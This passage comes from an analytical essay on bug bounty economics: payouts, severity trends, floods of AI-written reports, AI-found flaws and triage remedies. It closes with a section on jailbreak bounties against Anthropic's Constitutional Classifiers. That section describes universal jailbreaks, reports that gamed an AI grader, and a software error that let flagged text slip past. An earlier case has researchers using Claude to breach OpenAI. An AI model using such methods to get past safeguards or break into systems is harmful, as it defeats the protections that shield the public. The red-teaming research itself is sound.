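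The earlier studies suggest that a broad increase like this is an expensive way to find more flaws. If payments and flaws follow the power law fitted to Google's two data points, quadrupling the average payment would bring in about 53% more flaws and multiply the total bill by about six. OpenAI's program is younger and its products change quickly, so its researchers could respond quite differently. OpenAI may also care more about getting faster and better reports, or about keeping its best researchers, than about the number of flaws found.

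Google's spending rose again, from $11.8 million in 2024 to $17.1 million in 2025, but the number of researchers it paid grew by only 13%, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. The average per paid researcher therefore rose from roughly $17,900 to about $22,900. About a fifth of the 2025 total came from major events, so the increase doesn't show what the posted rewards achieved.

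If all large companies raised their rewards at once, the increase might buy less than Google's did. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, no major competitor changed its rewards during their study, so Google's program became more attractive relative to every other large one. Some of the extra flaws reported to Google may have come from people who would otherwise have searched another company's software. In a general increase, companies can't all gain researchers from one another, so the total number of flaws found rises only if people search longer, search more productively or enter the field. Neither elasticity study measured that across the whole market.

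## When severe bugs turn up

A count of bug bounty reports gives a critical flaw the same weight as a trivial one. If severe flaws are about as easy to find as other flaws, they should make up a steady share of reports even as the total falls. Their share should grow as the program ages if they are harder to find, and shrink if researchers look for them first because they pay best. Most of the evidence is indirect and uses payments as a stand-in for severity.

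### Later finds pay more

In the 35 HackerOne programs covered by *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, a program's total payout grows faster than its number of finds:

total paid = *a* × (number of finds)^1.27

Doubling the number of finds therefore multiplies the total cost by about 2.4. The payment for each new find grows roughly as the number of finds to the power 0.27, so the tenth find earns about 1.9 times as much as the first, and the hundredth about 3.5 times as much.

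Total payouts therefore fall more slowly than finds. The invented program received ten valid reports in its first week and 2.1 in week 52. If it also followed the payout curve, its average payment would be about 2.7 times as high in week 52 as in week 1. Its total weekly payouts would fall by 44%, while its weekly finds fell by 79%. If payments were proportional to harm, the program would still be removing more than half as much harm in week 52 as in week 1.

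But the curve averages over different sets of programs at different points. Only nine of the 35 programs had at least 90 finds, so the average payment for a hundredth find comes from at most nine programs, while the average for a tenth comes from nearly all 35. Suppose small companies always pay $200 and never reach 30 finds, while large ones always pay $600 and reach 100. The average payment will rise with the number of finds, even though no company paid more for later flaws.

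Payments can also rise within one program for reasons other than severity. The company may want to compensate researchers for the extra work of finding the remaining flaws, or it may just have raised its prices. In August 2013, Google (2013) announced that flaws in Chromium that had earned $1,000 could now earn up to $5,000. Anyone using payments to measure severity would conclude that Chromium's flaws had suddenly become much worse. Google also promised larger payments to researchers who accurately analysed how an attacker could exploit a flaw, so the same flaw could earn more with a better write-up. Google made further major changes to Chrome's rewards in August 2024.

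In some programs, payments contain almost no information about severity. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of the Chrome and Firefox programs. Chrome paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws, an average of about $1,160 each, with a few payments far above the average. Firefox paid a fixed $3,000 for each of 190 flaws, about $570,000 in total, so its payments don't show whether the flaws became more or less severe over those years.

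### Do researchers improve, or do the better ones stay?

HackerOne found a similar rise for individual researchers, whose average bounty grew with each successive find in a program. It averaged the payments for all first bounties, all second bounties and so on, across programs that had paid more than 100 bounties. HackerOne tells companies that keeping their researchers makes high-severity finds more likely, but it inferred this from the payments, and its graph does not plot severity.

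This rise could come entirely from weaker researchers leaving early. Suppose 90 researchers each find one $300 flaw and leave, while ten specialists each find ten $1,000 flaws. First bounties would average $370 and later ones $1,000, even though no specialist's finds became more valuable. Researchers probably also stay longer with programs that pay well, which would raise the average for later finds even if all researchers were equally skilled.

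Some learning is still plausible, because a person who knows a system well can search parts of it that newcomers don't understand. Maillart and colleagues calculated exponents that imply a researcher's tenth find within one program earns about 2.5 times as much as the first, while the tenth across all programs earns only about 1.7 times as much. General hacking skill would carry over to the next program, so the steeper rise within one program suggests that knowledge of a particular product matters. But the steeper rise could also come from companies rewarding loyalty. HackerOne tells researchers that most programs will steadily increase rewards as the quality and impact of a researcher's reports improve.

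HackerOne could separate these explanations by looking only at researchers who reached ten finds in a program and comparing the severity of each one's first and tenth finds. This comparison still would not show when severe flaws turn up in a program's life, because a newcomer can make a first find in the program's fifth year.

### What the browser records show

Finifter and colleagues found that Firefox had many more critical flaws than Chrome, and attributed this to a difference in the browsers' architecture. The severity of a flaw therefore depends partly on the software around it. Developers can make a whole class of flaws less severe, without finding any of them, by limiting what an attacker can do with one.

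MiraclePtr is a defence in Chrome against a common type of memory error. Under Google's current *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, if reviewers conclude that MiraclePtr protects against a reported flaw, they downgrade the flaw to an ordinary bug that earns no standard reward. The number of severe flaws on record could therefore fall when a defence like this arrives, even if researchers find as many memory errors as before. Under the same rules, Google typically focuses on flaws of medium severity and above, so researchers have little reason to report minor ones.

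Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) also changes Firefox's rules by requiring researchers to supply a simple, reproducible test case to earn a bounty. This should discourage reports of theoretical problems, so the share of severe flaws among the remaining reports could rise without Firefox becoming any more dangerous.

Shi and colleagues scored the severity of the 1,630 Firefox flaws in their study. Many more had a medium or high impact than a low one, and attackers could exploit all but two remotely without logging in. These figures combine nine years of flaws, so they don't show whether the severe ones came early or late. They used an old version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System throughout, because flaws reported before 2016 had no scores on the newer version. Mixing the two versions could make the flaws' severity appear to change when only the scale had changed.

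None of these figures gives severity by program age, so we can't tell from them whether severe flaws typically come early, late or evenly. Maillart and colleagues had data on payments but no severity ratings, and Sridhar and Ng could not adjust their HackerOne data for severity. Severe flaws can still turn up late, though. Wang and colleagues found that larger rewards brought a surge of top-tier reports to Google's main program, which was then about 14 years old.

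A company can't learn much from its own program about when severe bugs turn up, because they are too rare. If a program receives an average of two critical reports a year, and they arrive independently, it has a 37% chance of receiving none in any given six months. A platform could pool data from hundreds of programs, grouped by program age, but it would have to follow the same programs throughout. Otherwise the older groups would include only programs that companies had kept running.

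### How old severe flaws are when someone finds them

If severe flaws are harder to find, they should be older on average when someone finds them. Studies more often measure the time from a flaw's introduction to its repair than its age at discovery. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) gives averages of 847 to 1,473 days (about two to four years) from introduction to repair across several collections of open-source software, for flaws of all severities.

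*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) compares lifetimes by severity for 549 repaired flaws in Android. It traces repaired code back to its origin, as Shi and colleagues did, to estimate minimum and maximum lifetimes. The minimum was generally between 300 and 800 days and the maximum between 700 and 2,200. Some flaws of both high and low severity had maximum lifetimes of more than 6,000 days, longer than Android had existed, presumably because Android includes code from older projects. The method traces only deleted lines, so it can't date a flaw that developers repaired only by adding lines, such as a missing security check.

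Other studies disagree about whether severe flaws last longer. *Chasing the Clock* (2025) reports that in Java libraries from the Maven collection, low-severity flaws took the longest to fix, averaging 1,662 days, and critical flaws took the least time. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, also found that developers fixed critical flaws fastest, but the relationship was very weak, at −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. They contrast this with an Android study in which more severe flaws lasted longer.

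The studies may disagree because they measure different things. Przymus and colleagues measured from the date a flaw first became publicly visible, so their median of 34 days doesn't include how long it had gone unnoticed. The Android study they cite tried to measure from the flaw's introduction. Suppose a critical flaw goes unnoticed for 1,000 days and developers fix it in ten, while a minor one goes unnoticed for 400 days and then waits 900 days for a repair. The minor flaw has the longer lifetime, at 1,300 days against 1,010, although the critical one took more than twice as long to find.

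*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a flaw's age reveals almost nothing about how severe it is or how hard it was to find, which matters when reading announcements that AI has found a flaw many years old. A 20-year-old flaw may sit in code that no attacker can reach, while a two-week-old one may be exposed to anyone on the internet. Brokers or government contractors may also have known about an old flaw for years and kept it secret.

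This is convincing about severity but overstated about difficulty. A flaw that has survived thousands of hours of competent searching is probably hard to find, at least for the people who searched. But a flaw's age is a poor measure of how much searching it has survived, because some old code has been searched for thousands of hours and some has never been searched.

### Two ratings for one flaw

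Even a complete series of severity ratings would need careful interpretation, because people can rate the same flaw very differently. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) studied reports from HackerOne and Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. On Huntr, the company and the researcher agree on the rating during triage. Researchers usually earn more for more severe flaws, which gives them a reason to argue for a higher rating.

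Feng and colleagues compared Huntr's scores for four reports with those in the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue run by the US government, and found that three differed. One report was about a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. It scored 8.1 (high) on Huntr and 3.5 (low) in the database. The higher score was based on the assumption that an attacker could then take over the account, which the researcher had not claimed. Another flaw scored 9.3 (critical) on Huntr and 8.8 (high) in the database. Four reports are far too few to estimate how often scores differ, and Feng and colleagues note that no benchmark records how much independent raters disagree.

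Small differences of interpretation can matter because the score comes from eight judgements, such as whether an attacker needs an account or a victim has to click on something. In one of the reports, changing a single judgement moved the score by up to 1.4 points, enough to change the severity level.

Errors in the ratings can also create a false trend. Suppose researchers find 10 critical flaws and 190 others in a program's first year, and 10 critical flaws and 90 others in its third. If reviewers recognise 80% of the critical flaws but mislabel 5% of the others as critical, the expected number labelled critical falls from 17.5 to 12.5, although the true number hasn't changed. The errors also understate the rise in the critical share of flaws, which doubles from 5% to 10% but appears to rise only from about 9% to 12.5%.

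A company that changes who rates its flaws may see a larger false trend. Feng and colleagues had eight AI models, mostly from 2023 to early 2025, score 240 Huntr reports. With prompting alone, the best result matched the agreed severity level for only about half of the reports. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and when the prompt included an example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low. If a company handed its scoring to such a model, its flaws would suddenly appear more severe. Newer models may do better, though when Feng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the report about the email address, it also inferred an account takeover and scored the flaw 6.1, between the two published ratings.

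### How reports can halve while the danger remains

Severity scores also do not measure expected harm, which is the chance that an attacker uses a flaw multiplied by the resulting damage. A few rare flaws can account for nearly all of the total expected harm.

Suppose a website has 50 minor flaws and four severe ones. Researchers have a 20% chance of finding each minor flaw in a given month and a 1% chance of finding each severe one. A minor flaw left in place for the coming year has a 20% chance of leading to an attack that costs $2,000, so its expected harm is $400. A severe flaw left in place for the year has a 2% chance of leading to an attack that costs $5 million, so its expected harm is $100,000. The company repairs every reported flaw immediately and adds no new ones.

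| | Month 1 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected finds during the month | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Minor flaws left at the start | 50 | 25.6 |
| Severe flaws left at the start | 4 | 3.9 |
| Expected harm over the next year | $420,000 | $398,000 |

The monthly count has almost halved, but expected harm has fallen by only 5%. That 5% is an average that includes the small chance of finding a severe flaw. Researchers have an 89% chance of finding no severe flaws in the first three months, and expected harm then falls by only about 2%. Fixing a single severe flaw would remove five times as much expected harm as fixing all 50 minor ones.

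Payouts would be only a slightly better guide than the count. In Walshe and Simpson's data, a critical flaw earned about 35 times as much as a low-severity one, but each severe flaw in this example carries 250 times the expected harm of a minor one. If the company paid those average bounties, its expected monthly bill would fall by 43%.

The example depends on severe flaws being much harder to find than minor ones. If researchers had the same 20% chance of finding each severe flaw, expected harm would fall by 49% by month 4, and the falling count would be a good guide to the remaining danger.

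## Automated bug finding and the cost of checking reports

The number of people and tools searching for flaws usually changes gradually, but it jumped in 2025 and 2026 because AI models had become able to read code, look for flaws and write reports about them. Dataconomy reported that an AI agent called Xbow reached first place on HackerOne's global leaderboard in 2025. People with little security knowledge could use similar tools to write professional-looking reports about flaws that did not exist.

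False reports came first, and large numbers of valid ones followed in 2026. Someone has to check both, and the time this takes limits how much a company gains from the extra searching.

### From false reports to suspended programs

The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to 31 January 2026 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, explains why it ended in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In earlier years, somewhat more than 15% of submissions described real vulnerabilities. The share fell below 5% in 2025, so curl's team went from reading six or seven reports per real flaw to more than 20. Stenberg blames obvious AI-written nonsense and weaker reports from people whom AI had probably misled in less visible ways.

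He also suggests that researchers may have found the easy flaws in the first five years. That would lower the valid share even if nobody sent more false reports. But according to HackerOne's figures, the total number of reports curl received rose sharply over the previous four quarters, which a shortage of easy flaws can't explain. The valid share also doesn't show whether curl received fewer valid reports. If submissions triple while the share falls from 15% to 5%, the team learns of just as many flaws but has three times as many reports to read.

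Reports to other open-source programs, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same period in HackerOne's comparison, and Stenberg could not say why curl fared worse. Node.js soon had the same problem as curl. Its security team writes in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) that it received more low-quality reports over the winter holidays than it could handle. Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks, according to a company statement that Oyama and colleagues cite.

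On 27 March 2026, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund, paid for by software companies, that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software. It had paid for curl's bounties, and Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* puts its total awards since 2012 at more than $1.5 million. The fund pays only after a project's maintainers have confirmed, repaired and published a flaw, so false reports can't have used up its money. HackerOne (2026) said that AI-assisted research was finding more flaws, faster, and that the balance between finds and the capacity to repair them had shifted. The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, a split that makes less sense when flaws are harder to repair than to find.

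The fund was paying again by May, but at much lower rates. Lyons (2026) reports in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* that the reward for a medium-severity flaw had fallen from $1,843 to $297, and rewards for critical flaws had fallen by more than 75%. At least one researcher who had reported a flaw months earlier was paid at the new rate, so he lost money because of the backlog.

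Google followed on 1 October, when it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty program, which covers software such as the Go programming language. Google said automated submissions had risen significantly, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still considers some of these flaws under its cloud program and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), Google had already stopped accepting AI reports in March. If so, the earlier rule didn't keep them out, perhaps because reviewers often can't tell how someone produced a report.

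### What the new searchers found

Some maintainers who had complained about AI reports changed their minds during 2026. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Copilot or Culprit?* that Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman noticed a change from low-quality AI submissions to "real reports". At curl, the share of reports that were confirmed was back to around 16% by April, and in October Stenberg described the problem as "high volume, high quality".

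Ending payments may have helped curl by driving away people who sent nonsense for money. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced that curl would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. But ending payments can't explain why so many reports kept arriving, or why so many were good. Before the bounty ended, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

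Liu and colleagues also looked for the change in 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects from January 2024 to September 2026. The share of reports with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers ruled on, the share found valid rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter. These reports include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, so the figures don't directly measure quality in bounty programs. They do make it less likely that Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg received unusually good reports by chance.

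According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic's later model, Mythos Preview, found 271 bugs that Mozilla listed for Firefox 150, and 180 of those were high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Shi and colleagues counted 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities over nine years, or about 15 a month. The two counts may define a vulnerability differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of a 28-fold difference. By then, Mozilla had paid outsiders for Firefox flaws for many years, and its own staff and automated tools had searched the browser too.

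The increase extends well beyond browsers. In *SoK*, a survey of AI models' ability to find and fix flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined more than 300,000 public vulnerability records from the past decade. Disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and a growing share had a high or critical rating. Severity ratings are unreliable, and some of the growth could come from people reporting minor problems they would once have ignored. But reports of severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code also became several times more common. That increase is harder to dismiss, and new code can't explain it.

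Mythos Preview also found long-lived bugs in OpenBSD and the video tool FFmpeg, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* OpenBSD had already been through years of audits, and Zhao and Liu had already included FFmpeg in their 2016 fuzzing experiments. Anthropic reported the bugs among thousands of candidate vulnerabilities, some of which may be false alarms.

### Why an old slowdown can end suddenly

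The invented website with 10 easy flaws and 100 hard ones shows how this can happen. Researchers there found 0.55 flaws a week at first but only 0.045 a week after 200 weeks, when about 90 hard flaws were left. Suppose a new tool then makes them ten times as likely to find each hard flaw in a given week. The discovery rate rises to about 0.45 a week, close to where it started, even though the software hasn't changed. After another 200 weeks with the tool, about 33 flaws remain and the rate has fallen to 0.17 a week.

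The first slowdown happened partly because the easy flaws were gone and partly because of the limits on what those researchers could find. The second slowdown also depends on the limits of the tool, and the next tool may find flaws that this one usually misses.

AI tools also search for many more hours than people do, and ten times as many ordinary researchers would produce the same jump. The public records omit the hours that people and machines spend, so we can't use them to separate the effect of more searching from the effect of new abilities. The difference matters for forecasting because if AI mainly adds hours, each further doubling should turn up fewer flaws per hour, but if it brings new abilities, finds may surge again with each better model.

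Lbath and colleagues note that some people expect flaws to run out once AI has searched existing code. They consider it an open question whether searching depletes vulnerabilities, because one earlier study found no clear depletion in mature software, whereas OpenBSD showed a decline.

### What people contributed to the OpenAI breach

In September 2026 the security company Hacktron described how three of its researchers had used Claude to break into OpenAI (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*). They combined a flaw in an image-processing library that OpenAI's public help forum relied on with another in OpenAI's login system. Together the flaws gave them access to the accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. One of these accounts belonged to an OpenAI employee, and through it the researchers reached an internal code repository, less than 72 hours after they first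 investigated the image flaw.

Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw in the image library, but the researchers couldn't get it to produce a reliable exploit for the forum's standard software. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the same researchers had a working exploit for the same target overnight. The new model had turned a known flaw into a serious one.

The humans chose the targets, having decided a few months earlier to look at companies that develop leading AI models, and they returned to the problem when a better model appeared. They also decided where to stop, avoiding sensitive information and proving their access with a harmless proposed change to the code. An earlier Hacktron project against an outdated browser engine took about a week, some 20 hours of hands-on human guidance and $2,283 in model costs, according to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working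 Chrome exploit chain*. The comparison is loose, since Opus 5 may have needed much less help.

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid $6,500. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the researchers had spent under $3,000 on the AI models. That left more than $3,500 for the work of three skilled people, though Hacktron, which sells security tools, also gained publicity. The Hacker News quotes OpenAI as saying the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding" and adds that testing the forum was outside the bounty program.

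OpenAI's rules put the forum out of scope, so researchers who followed them would never have tested it, however many took part and however long they searched. An attacker has no reason to respect that boundary. A lack of critical reports is therefore evidence about the systems in scope, but only weak evidence about attack routes that start outside them.

### How more searching can fix fewer flaws

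Hacktron's report was easy to verify because OpenAI could see the proposed change in its own repository. Most reports take more work to check. Suppose a security team has 40 hours a week for checking and each report takes two hours, so it can check 20 a week. Before AI tools arrive, it receives 20 reports a week, three of which describe real flaws. It checks them all and gets the three flaws fixed.

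Now AI tools bring the total to 80 reports a week, four of them real. The valid share has fallen from 15% to 5%, roughly as it did at curl. If the team still checks 20 reports a week in order of arrival, it will eventually find only one real flaw a week. It then fixes two fewer flaws a week than before, even though searchers report one more. The backlog grows by 60 reports a week and reaches 600 after ten weeks, about 30 of them real. A report that arrives then will wait 30 weeks, long enough for an attacker to find the same flaw.

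Once the queue is full, the number of flaws confirmed each week is the number of reports checked multiplied by the share that are real, so extra reports help only if they raise that share. If the new reports were as good as the old ones, the 80 reports would contain 12 real flaws, but the team would still confirm only three and the other nine would wait in the queue. This is closer to curl's later problem of receiving many high-quality reports.

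Scanning tools can report more flaws than most teams could check by hand. In March 2026 OpenAI introduced Codex Security, an agent that finds flaws, tries to validate them and proposes repairs. The Hacker News reported that it scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days during a test and found 10,561 high-severity issues. At two hours per issue, one person would need about ten working years to check them all. The agent's own validation could shorten this a lot, but people still have to review the repairs.

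*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* separates these costs. To get the cost of one confirmed flaw, it adds the cost of generating candidate reports to the cost of checking them, then divides by the number that prove real:

cost per confirmed flaw = (generating cost + checking cost) ÷ (reports × share that are real)

If AI writes 100 reports for $1 each and an expert's time to check each one costs $200, the total is $20,100. Each confirmed flaw then costs $1,340 if 15% of the reports are real, and $4,020 if 5% are. Making the AI free would save less than 1%. Senders also have little reason to check their own work, because a false report costs them only $1 while someone else pays the $200 to check it.

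Public records don't yet show that repairs have slowed overall. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix, or from disclosure to attack. This is evidence against the most pessimistic predictions, and large companies may have added staff or automated much of their checking. But a reported flaw isn't published until someone reads the report, so records of published flaws could easily miss those in reports still waiting to be read.

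Maintainers are also starting to use AI. Liu and colleagues found that the share of maintainers' replies that involved AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in 2026. If AI becomes as good at rejecting false reports as it is at writing them, the imbalance between reporting and checking could disappear. Repairs would then be the main limit, and Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

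### Deposits, reputation and proof

Organisations can relieve the queue by discouraging weak reports or by making each report quicker to check. Most of the rules that Oyama and colleagues list discourage reports, while GitHub's demand for proof can also speed up checking:

| Remedy | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money for spam and low-effort AI reports, and refunds it for honest mistakes | Everyone who submits, at least temporarily |
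| Limit on newcomers | Immunefi allows them one report per 24 hours until their first paid report | New researchers |
| Reputation threshold | Node.js requires a minimum score on HackerOne | Researchers with a poor record or none |
| Proof | GitHub requires a working demonstration of the flaw | Everyone, including experts |
| Ban | Bugcrowd permanently bans people who submit low-effort reports in bulk | Mostly people who send spam |

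The invented team shows why the choice matters. In each case it has the same 40 hours a week:

| | Reports a week | Real ones | Flaws confirmed a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| AI tools, no remedy | 80 | 4 | 1 |
| Barrier that deters 75% of all reports | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Deposit that deters 90% of false reports and 25% of real ones | 10.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Proof that cuts each check to 30 minutes | 80 | 4 | 4 |

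A barrier that equally deters good and bad reports clears the backlog, so a real report no longer waits for months, but the team still fixes only one flaw a week. The deposit does better because it raises the share of reports that are real. Only the proof requirement lets the team benefit from the extra searching, provided people can supply proofs that reviewers can trust.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that reports backed by proof are more likely to be valid. Using AI to reproduce a bug was associated with 2.25 times the odds that the report was valid, and using it to diagnose the cause with 1.42 times the odds. Using AI to write the report had no such association. Careful reporters may be better at both finding and reproducing bugs, so these odds don't measure the effect of requiring a test. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated demonstrations, compared with 5.1% of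 the others. A demonstration that needs debugging can take longer to check than a plain description.

Liu and colleagues then followed their own advice when they submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. Only 25.5% of the reports in their larger data set were valid. The researchers were experts with an unusual incentive to be careful, so an ordinary crowd would probably do worse under the same rules.

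The best proof is one that a machine can check. Stenberg reports that AI-written nonsense has not been a problem in code changes proposed to curl, because about 200 automated jobs test each change before anyone needs to read it. Security reports usually lack such tests, but Mozilla now requires a reproducible test case, which comes close.

Some companies pay more for reports that are easy to verify, which gives researchers a reason to do part of the checking themselves. OpenAI, for example, offers bonuses for good documentation. Raising all rewards would also make false reports more tempting, since one lucky acceptance would make up for more rejections. Stenberg instead removed the rewards, which takes no effort to enforce. But he had earlier acknowledged, as Oyama and colleagues note, that even reducing rewards drives away some highly skilled researchers. He rejected an entry fee because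 international payments and refunds would create more work, and because it would exclude some people who had found real bugs.

Reputation rules also take little effort to apply, but they shut out newcomers, who accounted for most of the growth in finds after Google raised its rewards. Node.js lets people without a score contact its security team through a chat channel instead, so a determined newcomer can still report a bug.

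Even requiring proof can exclude valid reports. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but triagers closed the reports as merely informative because they wanted proof of exploitation. GitGuardian could have provided it only by using the keys, which would have amounted to an attack.

### What barriers do to honest researchers

Oyama and colleagues model what happens when a platform makes it harder for skilled researchers to take part. They treat all barriers as a single cost. A researcher joins if the expected payoff from searching covers that cost, and each additional researcher lowers the payoff for the others. When the cost rises, researchers leave until the payoff for those who remain covers it again. Attackers don't submit reports, so the barrier doesn't affect them directly.

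In the main example, raising the cost of taking part by 36% reduces the number of researchers from 25.8 to 8.8. Those who stay face less competition and search about 17% harder, but the group's total effort still drops by 60%. Attackers therefore reach severe flaws first about 41% more often. Expected damage rises by about 3.6 in the model's arbitrary units of money, while the company saves about 2.4 in bounties, so it loses about 1.2 before counting any savings on triage.

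The company also has fewer reports to check, because total search effort falls by about 5.58 units. The barrier therefore benefits the company only if triage costs more than 1.18 ÷ 5.58, or about 0.211, per unit of effort. This threshold is higher for companies that would suffer more from a breach, so a bank should be more reluctant to accept such barriers than a small online shop. The threshold has no direct equivalent in dollars, because it combines the cost of checking a report with the number of reports that a unit of effort produces.

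The group as a whole finds less, but a platform may not notice. Each remaining researcher's chance of being first to find a severe flaw rises by about a third, so average success and earnings per researcher improve.

The result also depends on the company leaving its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that adjusts its bounty to the new rules never gains from the barrier, whatever triage costs. If it wanted fewer researchers, it could lower its bounty and save money instead of letting the platform impose a burden that benefits nobody.

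None of the model's simulated reports are worthless, so it leaves out the main benefit of barriers, which is that people send less nonsense. It does measure what a company loses when honest experts leave. For a project in curl's position in 2025, the omitted benefit could easily have been larger than that loss. The model also overstates the damage from losing researchers if they and attackers mostly find different flaws.

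Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter that removes only worthless reports is better than a general barrier, as long as it rarely rejects honest ones. They also offer companies a test that doesn't require estimating the triage cost per unit of effort. A barrier has helped if it saves more on triage and bounties than the cost of a severe breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a barrier saves a company $30,000 a month but leads to one fewer valid severe report every ten months. If a breach would cost $200,000, the added damage is at most $20,000 a month, so the barrier has helped. If a breach would cost $2 million, the limit rises to $200,000 a month and the test is inconclusive, because attackers may never find the unreported flaws.

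## What jailbreak bounties and contests have found

AI developers also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make their models give output the safeguards should block, such as help with making a weapon. The largest rewards usually go to universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on all or most of a set of forbidden questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's reasoning behind this. Someone without expertise who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable answers at many steps, so a trick that works on one question is of limited use. The best participant in the paper's test got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If each step of a project independently had the same 60% chance of a detailed answer, someone attempting a ten-step project would get detailed answers at every step only 0.6% of the time.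 The paper presents such calculations as an illustration. Real steps are not independent, and people can look up a missing answer elsewhere, so the true obstacle is probably smaller.

### How a program decides that a jailbreak worked

A company can often confirm a software flaw by reproducing it, but it can't test instructions for a weapon by asking someone to follow them. Anthropic therefore measures how much detail an answer contains. It first asks a model without safeguards each forbidden question and lists the key details in the answers. An AI grader then checks how many of these details appear in a participant's answer. The answer passes if it scores at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

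Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader had trouble distinguishing harmless knowledge from information that would help an attacker. Many of the best-scoring reports in their test exploited the grading instead of defeating the safeguards, and were less useful than their scores implied.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 on a graduate-level science test. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A detailed answer can therefore be wrong in ways that a non-expert wouldn't notice. This makes some recorded successes less dangerous than they look, but the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

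### The 2024 test: many hours and no universal jailbreak

In its 2024 *Model safety bug bounty*, Anthropic invited researchers to attack unreleased safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak. The safeguards were "Constitutional Classifiers", separate AI models that check the user's messages and the main model's output and block anything that looks dangerous. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

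Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants submitted 113 reports over two months.

Unlike most software bounties, this one has an estimate of the hours people spent searching. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from usage logs, calibrated against the hours some participants reported. Their best estimate is 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 per active participant. Anthropic's summary gives the cautious figure of more than 3,000. Even that could be too high if participants exaggerated their hours.

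No report contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail of the unguarded model, but nine contained answers to more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes, or roughly $20 per hour of searching.

More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest. When a program requires answers to every question, its result therefore depends heavily on the hardest one, and a different set of ten questions could have produced a different result.

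One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked. This makes sense for judging the classifier, but an attacker could still have exploited the error.

The safeguards also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the test measured how well a crowd did against a system too strict for Anthropic to release.

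### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results. The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | 2024 test | February 2025 challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
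| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after a first submission | Automatic grading during the challenge |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
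| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

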